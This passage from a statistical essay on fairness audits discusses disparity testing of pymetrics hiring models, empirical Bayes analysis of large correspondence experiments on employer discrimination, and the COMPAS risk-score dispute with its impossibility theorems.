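Black and Hispanic applicants submitted similar numbers of applications, roughly 200 and 180 per position tested, and differed mainly in the size of their gaps. The average impact ratio across positions was 0.84 for Black applicants and 0.92 for Hispanic applicants. Asian applicants had a smaller average gap than Black applicants, with a ratio of 0.87, but they submitted nearly 900 applications per position, which makes a gap of any given size easier to distinguish from chance (own calculations of applications per position).

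Most of the disparity findings for Hispanic applicants that disappeared probably came from positions with few Hispanic applicants. If 700 White and 180 Hispanic people apply and the tool recommends 58% and 46.4% of them, the ratio of the two rates is 0.8 and the p-value is about 0.005 (own calculation). A ratio below 0.8 with a p-value of 0.03 or 0.04 therefore usually comes from a smaller sample.

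Before correction, the researchers found disparities for Hispanic applicants in 46 of 748 positions, which chance alone could have produced. With a fair tool, a given group's rate has a 2.5% to 7.3% chance of being significantly below the highest of four, depending on the groups' relative sizes. We would therefore expect between 19 and 55 findings for Hispanic applicants by chance. For Black applicants, we would expect between 19 and 56 in 772 positions, far fewer than the 136 the researchers found (own calculations, using a normal approximation). A finding also required a ratio below 0.8, which would lower the numbers expected by chance.

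The paper does not specify whether the researchers corrected each group's tests separately or all 3,280 together, which affects how far to trust the smaller counts. The 5% limit applies to each group if they corrected separately, but only to the 139 remaining findings as a whole if they corrected jointly. In the joint case, about seven findings could be false on average, and these could include most of the ten Hispanic and White findings without breaching the limit.

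The number of findings also overstates how many separate models had a problem. The records contain 1,746 positions but only 555 models, so one model can produce findings in several positions.

### A reference group chosen after seeing the data

The four-fifths rule uses the group with the highest selection rate as the reference group. An auditor can identify that group only from the results, and part of its lead is probably due to luck.

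Suppose a tool is fair and an auditor decides in advance to compare Black applicants with White applicants. At the 5% significance level, the Black selection rate will be significantly lower about 2.5% of the time, because half of the false positives are gaps in the opposite direction. If the auditor instead compares Black applicants with whichever of four equally large groups had the highest selection rate, the chance rises to about 6.3%. With eight groups, it is about 11.5% (own calculations).

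When Bommasani and colleagues compared four racial groups, White applicants had an average impact ratio of 0.96 across positions. When they split the racial groups by sex into eight groups, the average fell to 0.91 for White women and 0.92 for White men. The split hardly changed the pooled selection rate, which was 58.2% for White women and 58.3% for White men. With more groups, the highest selection rate in each position tends to be higher, so the same selection rate gives a lower ratio.

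This is also how men and women can both appear to be at a disadvantage. Their average ratios were 0.98 and 0.96. If a tool recommends 55% of women and 50% of men for one job, and the reverse for another, each sex has ratios of 1 and 0.91, which average about 0.95, even though neither does worse overall.

*Gender equity in hiring*, a study of a personality-based hiring algorithm, shows how much an average ratio depends on which gender is compared with which. Of 208 models, 124 had female-to-male ratios of 1 or below, averaging 0.91. The other 84 favoured women, and their male-to-female ratios averaged 0.90. If the female-to-male ratio is used for all 208 models, the average is roughly 0.99 (own calculation). The individual gaps may still be real, but the averages of 0.91 and 0.90 are below 1 partly because the models were sorted by result.

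The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not correct this bias, because it uses the p-values unchanged. With four groups, the true chance of so large a shortfall can be up to one and a half times the stated p-value, so the limit on the false discovery rate could be 7.5% instead of 5%. That would change little about the findings for Black and Asian applicants. With eight groups, the limit could be as high as 17.5% (own calculations), which makes the results for combinations of race and sex less certain. After correction, the researchers found adverse impact against Black women in 8.5% of positions and against Black men in 9.7%.

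An auditor can avoid the problem by naming the reference group in advance or comparing each group with everyone else. An auditor can also use Tukey's range test, which accounts for the search for the highest rate. With four equally large groups, it raises the cut-off for z from 1.96 to about 2.57. But Bommasani and colleagues were following the legal standard, and an auditor who changes the reference group no longer applies the four-fifths rule as written.

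The choice also affects estimates of harm. The researchers calculate that, in the positions with adverse impact, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have succeeded if the tool had recommended them at the highest group's rate. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the highest rate is partly due to luck and the analysis covers only positions where the gap looked large.

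### What missing data hide

About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. Employers decide whether pymetrics may collect this information, and much of the missing data may come from employers that did not allow it. Roughly half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact against White or Asian applicants, and about 56% had too little to test for it against Black or Hispanic applicants.

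Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact. This is reasonable for the number of positions and applicants affected, since some untested positions presumably have gaps too. But the untested positions are smaller on average or belong to employers that collected less data, and their rate could be higher or lower than 10.6%, so that figure isn't necessarily too low.

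Even for the positions that were tested, the tests often had little power to detect a disparity. In the earlier example, the tool truly recommends 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants. With 800 White and 200 Black applicants, the two tests together would detect this disparity about 79% of the time. With 80 and 20, they would detect it about 23% of the time. If the correction lowered the significance cut-off to 0.005, the chance of detection would fall to about 5% for the smaller position and barely change for the larger one (own calculations).

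### For and against pooling

The company's earlier analysis of its own tool averaged results across many jobs and found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues call reliance on pooled data "an improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the US guidance, which is meant to show when a single employer discriminates. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

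Stanford HAI illustrates the objection with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
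| Pooled | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the selection rates are exactly equal when the data are pooled. A Black applicant rejected for a finance job doesn't benefit from the warehouse's preference for Black applicants.

Opposite gaps this large seem to have been rare at pymetrics, where only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants after correction. The pooled ratio passes mainly because positions with severe gaps are averaged with many others. Even averaging within an occupation can hide them. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although one position in six had a finding.

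Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose a vendor recommends 80% of applicants for one job and 40% for another, regardless of race. If 800 White and 200 Black people apply for the first, and 200 White and 800 Black people for the second, the pooled rates are 72% for White applicants and 48% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.67, although the vendor recommends both groups at the same rate within each job (own calculation). This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups changes or reverses a pattern found within them. A vendor therefore has its own reason to want each job analyzed separately.

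Combining data can reveal a gap that many small positions share but that is too small to detect in any one of them. DCI Consulting (2014), which advises employers on such analyses, considers combining data generally reasonable when applicants and the circumstances of selection are similar. It also describes a case in which a judge questioned whether the applicant pools of different municipalities were alike and refused to combine their data, even though a larger sample might have changed the result.

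Auditors can gain much of the benefit without merging the applicants into one pool. A stratified test, such as the Mantel-Haenszel test, compares the groups within each position and then adds up the differences. For example, 20 positions might each have 80 White and 20 Black applicants, of whom the tool recommends 60% and 45%, respectively. In each position z is 1.2, which is not significant, but the combined z is about 5.4 (own calculation). Because the test compares only applicants for the same job, differences in which jobs people apply for cannot create a false gap. Large gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out, so auditors still need to test individual positions.

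Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact per position, and note that New York City's instructions for bias audits appear to call for merged data. Measuring per position would reveal more real gaps but greatly increase the number of tests. A vendor with 1,746 positions and four racial groups could face almost 7,000 tests.

### What an investigator might do with uncorrected results

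In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcing the law, since the EEOC can choose to investigate employers whose positions show adverse impact. An investigation can begin with weaker evidence than a court would need to find a violation. The study cannot establish a violation in any case, because it has no independent measure of applicants' ability and cannot show whether a less discriminatory alternative would have met the employers' needs.

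How well this argument works depends on the group. Even on the least favourable assumption above, chance would account for at most 56 of the 136 uncorrected findings for Black applicants, so most would be worth investigating. All 46 findings for Hispanic applicants could be due to chance. An agency that used the same uncorrected cut-off for both groups might waste much of its effort on the findings for Hispanic applicants.

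Auditing one employer at a time reduces the problem but does not remove it. Employers in the study averaged 11 positions each. If a fair tool screens four groups of 100 applicants for each of 11 positions, the chance of at least one significant gap between two groups is about 92%, and with groups this small, nearly all such gaps would also fail the four-fifths rule (own calculation). An investigator who picks an employer because of its worst position should therefore retest the gap on later applicants.

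The EEOC may currently make little use of either list. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* reports that the agency's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 shifts its focus away from disparate-impact claims, which this kind of evidence supports.

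## Employers tested with fictitious applicants: how many apparent gaps are real

An investigator with a list of suspicious positions, like those at pymetrics, needs to know how many of the gaps are real. The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections start from each gap's p-value. Another approach first estimates how much the groups or employers truly differ overall, then uses that estimate to judge each one. Economists applied this approach to 108 of the largest US employers. They flagged 23 for discriminating against Black applicants and expected about one of the 23 to be a mistake.

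### Measured gaps are too wide on average

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 20 groups of 100 people, and the model's true accuracy is 80% for every group. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or four percentage points. The highest and lowest of 20 such results differ by about 3.7 standard deviations on average, so the audit will typically show a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst groups. If the auditor splits the same 2,000 people into 40 groups of 50, the typical gap grows to about 24 points (own calculations).

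In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) divided 5,000 simulated people into between five and 150 groups and tested six common measures of disparity, including the best-to-worst gap, the average distance from the mean and the variance. All six overstated the true differences between groups, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A developer who compares 15 age groups and 40 language groups could therefore conclude that a model's performance varies more by language than by age when the true differences are the same. The developer might then make the model less accurate for everyone to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

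For the variance, the size of the error is easy to work out. Let group k's measured accuracy be Yₖ = μₖ + eₖ, where μₖ is its true accuracy and eₖ is independent noise with mean zero and variance σₖ². The observed variance of K groups is

Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) = (ΣYₖ² − KȲ²) / (K − 1)

On average, noise adds σₖ² to each Yₖ², or Σσₖ² in total. It also adds Σσₖ²/K² to Ȳ², and so Σσₖ²/K to KȲ². The net addition to the numerator is Σσₖ² × (K − 1)/K, and dividing by K − 1 leaves Σσₖ²/K, which is the average sampling variance. The correction subtracts it:

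estimated true variance = observed variance − average sampling variance

If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero. In the example, each group's sampling variance is 4², or 16 squared points. The observed variance also averages 16, so the difference averages zero. If the 20 results instead had a standard deviation of five points, the estimated true variance would be 25 − 16 = 9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of three points.

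A single audit gives only a rough estimate, though. With 20 groups that the model treats identically, the observed variance would still reach 25 about 6% of the time (own calculation). The correction also works poorly for tiny groups, whose measured accuracy is the noisiest. Lum and colleagues estimate a group's sampling variance as Y(1 − Y)/n, which is always zero for a group of one because its measured accuracy is either 0% or 100%.

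Auditors often measure uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data. Resampling adds its own noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal true accuracy 1,000 times, and the usual 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never included the true value of zero. After they subtracted both sources of noise, more than 99% of the intervals included it. They also tested a model that predicts high incomes from census data. The usual intervals indicated that its success in identifying high earners varied by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. The researchers warn that leaving small groups out of the audit would marginalise those groups further.

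### Judging one job from a few applications

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious applications to real jobs and randomly assign the names. They usually send only a few applications to each job, which is enough to measure average discrimination across employers but not to judge any one employer. For example, if an employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, it might call back only the two with white names. An employer who picked two of the four at random would do this one time in six, so Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17.

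Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, learn more from such a result by using evidence from all the other jobs, a method called empirical Bayes. Bayes' rule starts with a prior probability that an employer discriminates when filling a job, then updates it with the evidence from that job's callbacks to give a posterior probability. The method is "empirical" because the researcher estimates the prior from all the jobs instead of assuming it.

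Kline and Walters's main example uses an experiment by Nunley and colleagues, who applied to 2,305 jobs for recent college graduates. Kline and Walters fitted a model in which each job either ignores race or discriminates against Black applicants to a fixed degree. They estimated that about 17% of jobs discriminate, and do so severely, so the prior odds are 17 to 83, or about 0.2. Among jobs that call back both white applicants and neither Black one, they estimated that 62% discriminate. This implies that the pattern is about eight times as common among discriminating jobs as among the others. If only 2% of jobs discriminated, the probability that a job with the same callbacks discriminates would be about 14% (own calculations).

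The estimate also depends on the model. Kline and Walters calculate that at least 85% of jobs with this pattern discriminate, using a method that assumes much less about how discrimination varies. The 62% estimate is well below that minimum, though the minimum is itself estimated from limited data. A regulator who required 80% certainty would act on the 85% figure but not on the 62%.

How much certainty to require depends on the costs of the two possible errors. If p is the posterior probability that an employer discriminates, accusing it is worthwhile when

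p × (cost of missing a discriminator) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false accusation)

If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed discriminator, p must exceed 80%. Kline and Walters instead model a regulator who investigates when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, but this also reduces to a threshold for p.

Unlike Bonferroni's cut-off, this threshold stays the same however many employers the regulator tests. If every accused employer has at least an 80% probability of discriminating, then on average no more than a fifth of the accusations will be wrong, whether the regulator examined ten jobs or 10,000. This guarantee depends on how accurate the prior is.

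With four applications per job, a regulator using an 80% threshold would make almost no accusations. With ten, five for each race, Kline and Walters estimate that the regulator would catch about 7.5% of discriminating jobs and accuse fewer than 0.2% of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, that means about 13 of the 170 that discriminate and at most two of the 830 that don't (own calculation). The share caught rises to about 10% if the regulator sends strong applications with Black names and weak ones with white names.

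A conventional test at the 1% level would do worse. It limits the share of fair jobs that the regulator accuses, but a large share of the accused jobs can still be fair. Kline and Walters found that, with four applications per job, a regulator using this test would accuse jobs with as little as a 33% probability of discriminating, and most of its accusations would be wrong.

A regulator who doesn't trust the model and wants to limit the worst outcome consistent with the data would raise the threshold only slightly, from 80% to 83%. Distrust of the model would matter much more if the starting threshold were lower, such as 40%.

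### 83,000 applications to 108 companies

To judge whole companies, Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 Fortune 500 firms, each job in a different county. They planned to send four pairs of applications for each job, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. An employer who responds to the name is treating people differently because of race, which US law forbids outright, so this evidence does not rely on the disparate-impact claims that the EEOC has moved away from.

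Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points on average. With the variance correction that Lum and colleagues use, the estimated standard deviation of the true gaps across firms was 1.9 points. The researchers show that this correction amounts to checking whether a gap at one of a firm's jobs recurs at its other jobs, which would suggest a real company-wide gap rather than noise. The estimate was 1.7 points when they compared only jobs from different rounds of the experiment, and 1.8 points when they compared only jobs in different states.

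For gender, the average gap was close to zero, but the standard deviation across firms was 2.7 points because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Someone who saw only the average might have concluded that employers treated men and women alike.

The researchers also estimated the distribution of true racial gaps by finding the one that best reproduced the observed gaps once the known amount of noise was added. On this estimate, the most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for 46% of the contacts Black applicants lost, and the least discriminatory fifth for less than 5%. Ranking the firms by their measured gaps would have overstated this concentration, because some firms rank at the top partly by chance. Industry explained roughly half of the variation between firms. The gaps differed little between the hiring platforms the firms used, which suggests that screening software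 was not the main cause.

### Which firms to flag

In one-sided tests for discrimination against Black applicants, 31 of the 108 firms had a p-value below 0.05. If none of the firms discriminated, about five would have a p-value that low by chance.

Kline and colleagues estimated how many of the 108 firms could be fair, whereas the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows for the possibility that all of them are. The p-values of firms with no gap should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 45% of them should be above 0.55. The published figures imply that 19 firms had p-values that high, which suggests that about 19/0.45, or 42, have no gap. This estimate, 39% of the firms, is an upper limit because some firms that discriminate also have high p-values.

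With 42 fair firms instead of 108, the expected number of false findings at any cut-off is much lower. The 23rd-smallest p-value is 0.0257. A cut-off there would produce about 42 × 0.0257 = 1.08 false findings, or 4.7% of the 23 firms flagged. The choice of method makes a large difference (the first two counts are own calculations from the published p-values):

| Method | Firms flagged |
|---|---|
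| Bonferroni at 5% | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 15 |
| False discovery rate of 5%, using the estimated share of fair firms | 23 |
| No correction, p below 0.05 | 31 |

Even the uncorrected list would be fairly reliable here, with about two false findings among the 31. For gender, 14 firms had p-values below 0.05 in two-sided tests. But up to 83% of the 108 firms may have had no gap, so four or five of those 14 findings could be false (own calculations). Limiting the false discovery rate to 5% left only one firm flagged for gender discrimination, a clothing retailer that favoured women.

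The count of 23 depends heavily on the use of one-sided tests. It falls to eight with two-sided tests, which also allow for discrimination against white applicants. The one-sided tests are reasonable, since the experiment found no sign that any firm favoured Black applicants. A much more cautious estimate of the share of fair firms lowers the count only to 20.

The 23 firms accounted for about 37% of the contacts lost to racial discrimination. Six of them were among the eight car dealers and related businesses in the experiment. Kline and colleagues also estimate that discrimination occurred in at least 20% of the jobs at the 23 firms, so a few rogue managers are unlikely to explain it. They did not publish the firms' names in this paper.

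### The report card

In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) went on to grade 97 of the firms. They score each pair of firms on whether the grades correctly rank which one discriminates more. A correct ranking adds 0.25 points, a wrong one subtracts 1 and a tie adds nothing, so ranking one firm above another raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds 1/1.25, or 80%. This is the same four-to-one rule as before, applied to comparisons between firms. They then choose the set of grades with the highest expected total score across all pairs.

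Their preferred version has four grades. The five firms with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade showed very small gaps. Kline and colleagues planned to name the firms after peer review, and the results reached the national press in April 2024. In *Resume Experiment Reveals Racial Bias Still Plagues Applicants To Major U.S. Companies*, Catacora (2024) relays a New York Times report that employers contacted presumed white applicants 9.5% more often on average.

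The researchers estimate that the grades misrank 5.2% of all pairs of firms, but that includes pairs with the same grade, which cannot be misranked. The expected rank correlation between the grades and true discrimination, defined as the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, is 0.32. This implies that the grades rank about 37% of pairs correctly and 5% wrongly, and leave 58% tied. For a reader comparing two named companies with different grades, the chance that the order is wrong is therefore about 12% (own calculations).

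A firm's grade also depends partly on its industry, so its competitors' behaviour can make its grade worse. When the grades use industry data, they explain 47% of the variation between firms rather than 19%, and five firms rather than two get the worst grade. Using industry data makes sense for an agency deciding where to investigate, but it is harder to defend in a public verdict on a named company.

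### When shrinkage hides an outlier

Empirical Bayes estimates usually involve shrinkage, which means pulling each measured result toward the average. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

w × measured result + (1 − w) × average, where w = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

Noisier results get a smaller weight w, so they move further. This reduces the total error across all groups, but it can hide a small group that the system really does treat badly.

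Shrinkage is most likely to hide a real problem in the groups with the least data. In the earlier example, the model had an average accuracy of 80% and a true standard deviation of three points between groups. If the model is only 60% accurate for a group of 25 people, and the audit measures exactly that, the group's sampling variance is 0.6 × 0.4/25, or 96 squared points. Then w is 9/105, or 0.09, and the shrunken estimate is 78.3%, which reduces a real shortfall of 20 points to 1.7. For a group of 1,000 with the same measured accuracy, the estimate would be about 64% (own calculations).

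Reporting a margin of error doesn't solve this. The usual 95% interval for the group of 25 would run from about 73% to 84% (own calculation), which excludes the true figure. The formula assumes that true accuracies follow a normal curve, on which a group 20 points below average is almost impossible.

A better method is to estimate from the data whether extreme cases exist. Kline and colleagues' estimated distribution of racial gaps has a long tail of firms that discriminate heavily, so their method shrinks very large gaps less. The worst firm's measured gap was 9.5 points, with a standard error of two. The simple formula would reduce that to about 5.5 points (own calculation), but their estimate was 8.4. They also tested the method by using the first three rounds of the experiment to predict the gaps in the last two, and found a correlation of 0.7 after allowing for noise.

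This answer works less well for a typical fairness audit. Kline and colleagues had 108 firms and hundreds of applications to most of them, whereas an auditor with 20 demographic groups has too few to learn how common extreme cases are. The method also treats the groups as interchangeable before any data are collected, but an auditor may have good reason to expect a problem for a particular group, such as speakers of a dialect missing from a speech system's training data. It would be safer to publish the raw and shrunken estimates side by side and collect more data on any small group where the two differ widely.

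## COMPAS: fairness measures that cannot all be met at once

The methods described so far separate real gaps from noise, but noise hardly mattered in the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness. Two sides studied the same defendants and calculated correctly, yet one concluded that the COMPAS risk score was biased against Black people and the other concluded that it was not.

The score came from COMPAS, a tool that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. US courts consult such ratings when deciding bail, parole and sentencing. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased, and its developer, Northpointe, disputed the analysis. Ferrara and colleagues, like many other researchers, later tested their methods on the records ProPublica had collected.

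### Two readings of one table

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores of people assessed before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 to their criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as "higher risk."

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
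| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its case on two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher-risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk, was much higher for white defendants. Both differences favoured white defendants.

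Northpointe replied that the higher-risk label meant the same thing for both races. Among defendants given that label, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV), and equal PPVs are known as predictive parity. On this measure the tool was, if anything, slightly lenient towards Black defendants. A related standard, calibration, requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group, and other researchers found that COMPAS roughly met it.

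The gap in false positive rates is almost 13 standard errors wide, so chance cannot explain it. The gap in PPV has a p-value of about 0.05, so predictive parity holds only approximately. With twice as much data and the same percentages, that gap would have been significant too (own calculations).

Raising ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought too low, did not remove the gap. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have the label. Differences in criminal history do not explain the whole gap either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the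 seriousness of the charge.

Such a gap matters if courts act on the label. If a higher-risk label added a year to a defendant's sentence, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants (own calculation, using Chouldechova's formula).

### The identity that links the measures

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' numbers are tied together. Take a group of n people with base rate p. Of the pn people who reoffend, the tool catches a share of 1 − FNR, so the number of true positives is

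TP = pn(1 − FNR)

Of the (1 − p)n people who don't reoffend, the tool wrongly labels a share equal to the FPR, so the number of false positives is

FP = (1 − p)n × FPR

The PPV is TP/(TP + FP), which means that FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the first two expressions into FP/TP and solving for the FPR gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For Black defendants in Broward County, this gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448, the false positive rate in the table. The identity holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes and labels at least some reoffenders correctly, because it only rearranges the four counts.

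If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, and the FPRs must differ whenever the base rates do. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for everyone. The last two factors multiply to 0.433, so a group with a base rate of 0.4 has an FPR of 0.667 × 0.433, or 29%, and a group with a base rate of 0.5 has one of 43%. Here are five groups of 1,000 people each (own calculations):

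| Base rate | Reoffenders labelled higher risk | Others labelled higher risk | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 130 of 200 | 87 of 800 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 195 of 300 | 130 of 700 | 19% |
| 0.4 | 260 of 400 | 173 of 600 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 325 of 500 | 217 of 500 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 390 of 600 | 260 of 400 | 65% |

The tool has the same PPV and FNR in every row, but in the last group it labels 65% of those who reoffend and 65% of those who don't, so the label gives no information about who will reoffend. No tool could have these values for a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.7, because it would need 303 false positives and only 300 people in the group don't reoffend.

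### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome.
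- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. With equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as a score would meet all three, but a judge couldn't use it to distinguish between defendants.

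The core of the proof takes two lines. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, or

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If two groups share the same x and y but have different base rates, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any method of producing the scores, including a judge estimating risk without software.

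### Choosing which gap to accept

A developer can still choose which measure differs between the groups. Chouldechova considers keeping the PPVs equal and lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants. The tool would then have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% in the actual data.

The alternative is to equalise both error rates and let the PPVs differ, which may require a separate cut-off for each race. Suppose both races had COMPAS's overall error rates, an FPR of 32% and an FNR of 37%. The PPV would then be about 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. The shares labelled higher-risk would be 48% and 44%, much closer than the actual 59% and 35% (own calculations). Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in some cases. The drawback is that the same label would imply a different risk depending on race,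 which gives a judge a reason to treat people with the same label differently.

Some of these conflicts are small. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a minimum for the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in false positive and true positive rates (the true positive rate is 1 − FNR). This minimum is the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between a group's true and false positive rates. For COMPAS it is about 3.5 percentage points, whereas the actual total is about 45 (own calculations). The difference in base rates alone therefore doesn't force error gaps as wide as those ProPublica found. Those gaps follow from the base rates together with roughly equal PPVs, which the minimum doesn't take into account.

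Equalizing error rates can make predictions worse for one group, however. On COMPAS and two income datasets, Matsui Smola and Smola found that making the rates exactly equal reduced accuracy only for the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

### More groups, wider gaps

The conflict gets worse as an audit divides people more finely. When an auditor splits a group in two, the group's base rate lies between those of its parts, so the split can't narrow the range of base rates across groups. It widens the range unless the highest and lowest rates stay the same.

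Suppose two racial groups have base rates of 0.4 and 0.5, and each is 80% men. Splitting them by sex might give base rates of 0.45 for men and 0.2 for women in the first group, and 0.55 and 0.3 in the second. If the PPV is still 0.6 and the FNR 0.35 for everyone, the false positive rates go from 29% and 43% before the split to between 11% and 53% after it. The audit now has six pairs of groups to compare instead of one, and the groups in each pair must differ on at least one measure (own calculations).

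In the Broward County data, Black and white defendants whom COMPAS labeled higher-risk reoffended at roughly the same rate, but men and women with that label did not. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, which an audit by race alone would not reveal.

Combining a few attributes can produce thousands of groups, as in the European case with 2,592. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) warns that requiring equal false negative rates adds a constraint for each group, and that with so many groups there may be no acceptable model that satisfies them all.

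Gaps that follow from base rates are real, so a correction for multiple comparisons makes them statistically insignificant only in small samples. With 100 non-reoffenders in each of two groups, false positive rates of 29% and 43% differ with a p-value of about 0.03, which is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 190 pairs among 20 groups. With 1,000 in each group, the p-value is below one in a billion, and the gap remains significant after the correction (own calculations).

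Checking more measures, like checking more groups, makes a finding of disparity more likely. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, no finite list of measures can rule out a gap on some further measure, even when base rates are equal. Such a gap need not harm anyone, because their definition of a measure includes the average of almost any function of the data. In the COMPAS data, satisfying the two most informative measures left a difference too small to detect.

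### How far approximate equality goes

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, which hardly any auditor demands. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that if the FPR, FNR and PPV may each differ between groups by up to five percentage points, many combinations of the three are possible when base rates differ by up to ten points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20.

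The earlier example bears this out. For the groups with base rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the following rates satisfy the identity and stay within the margin (own calculations):

| | Base rate 0.4 | Base rate 0.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 33.5% | 38.5% | 5.0 |
| False negative rate | 32.5% | 37.5% | 5.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 57.3% | 61.9% | 4.6 |

A 14-point gap on one measure has become three gaps of about five points each. But this is close to the most the margin allows. At about this level of accuracy, base rates near 0.45 can differ by only about 10.5 points before a gap exceeds the margin (own calculation).

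With many groups, every pair has to meet the fairness measures, including the groups with the lowest and highest base rates. If the groups with base rates of 0.2 and 0.6 had the error rates in the table, their PPVs would be 33% and 71%. The PPVs differ this much because they depend on the odds p/(1 − p), the first factor of the identity. The odds differ by a factor of 1.5 between base rates of 0.4 and 0.5, which small gaps in the three measures can account for, but by a factor of six between 0.2 and 0.6 (own calculations).

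Odds also help explain why Bell and colleagues found more ways to meet all three conditions when base rates were near 50%. Base rates of 0.1 and 0.2 are only ten points apart, but the odds at 0.2 are 2.25 times those at 0.1. In one of their datasets, about 11% of boys and 4% of girls had the outcome on a Ukrainian school test. The gap was only 6.4 points, yet no selection of pupils met all three conditions. Rare outcomes are common in fairness audits, so a rule of thumb based on the gap in points would overestimate how often the conditions can be met together.

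Bell and colleagues tested 32 combinations of a dataset, an outcome and an attribute such as sex or race, and only three had no solution. That is encouraging, but the test was easier to pass than a real audit, partly because they searched for a suitable set of people when the outcomes were already known. It may be that no model could find that set from the information available beforehand, and they leave the search for such models to later work.

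Second, some of the solutions would be of little use. In data on diabetes risk, 90% of women and 45% of men had the disease. The experiment required 30% of the selections to be wrong and the PPVs for men and women to be close. About 70% of the women selected would therefore have diabetes, so a woman on the list would be less likely to have it than a woman chosen at random from the data.

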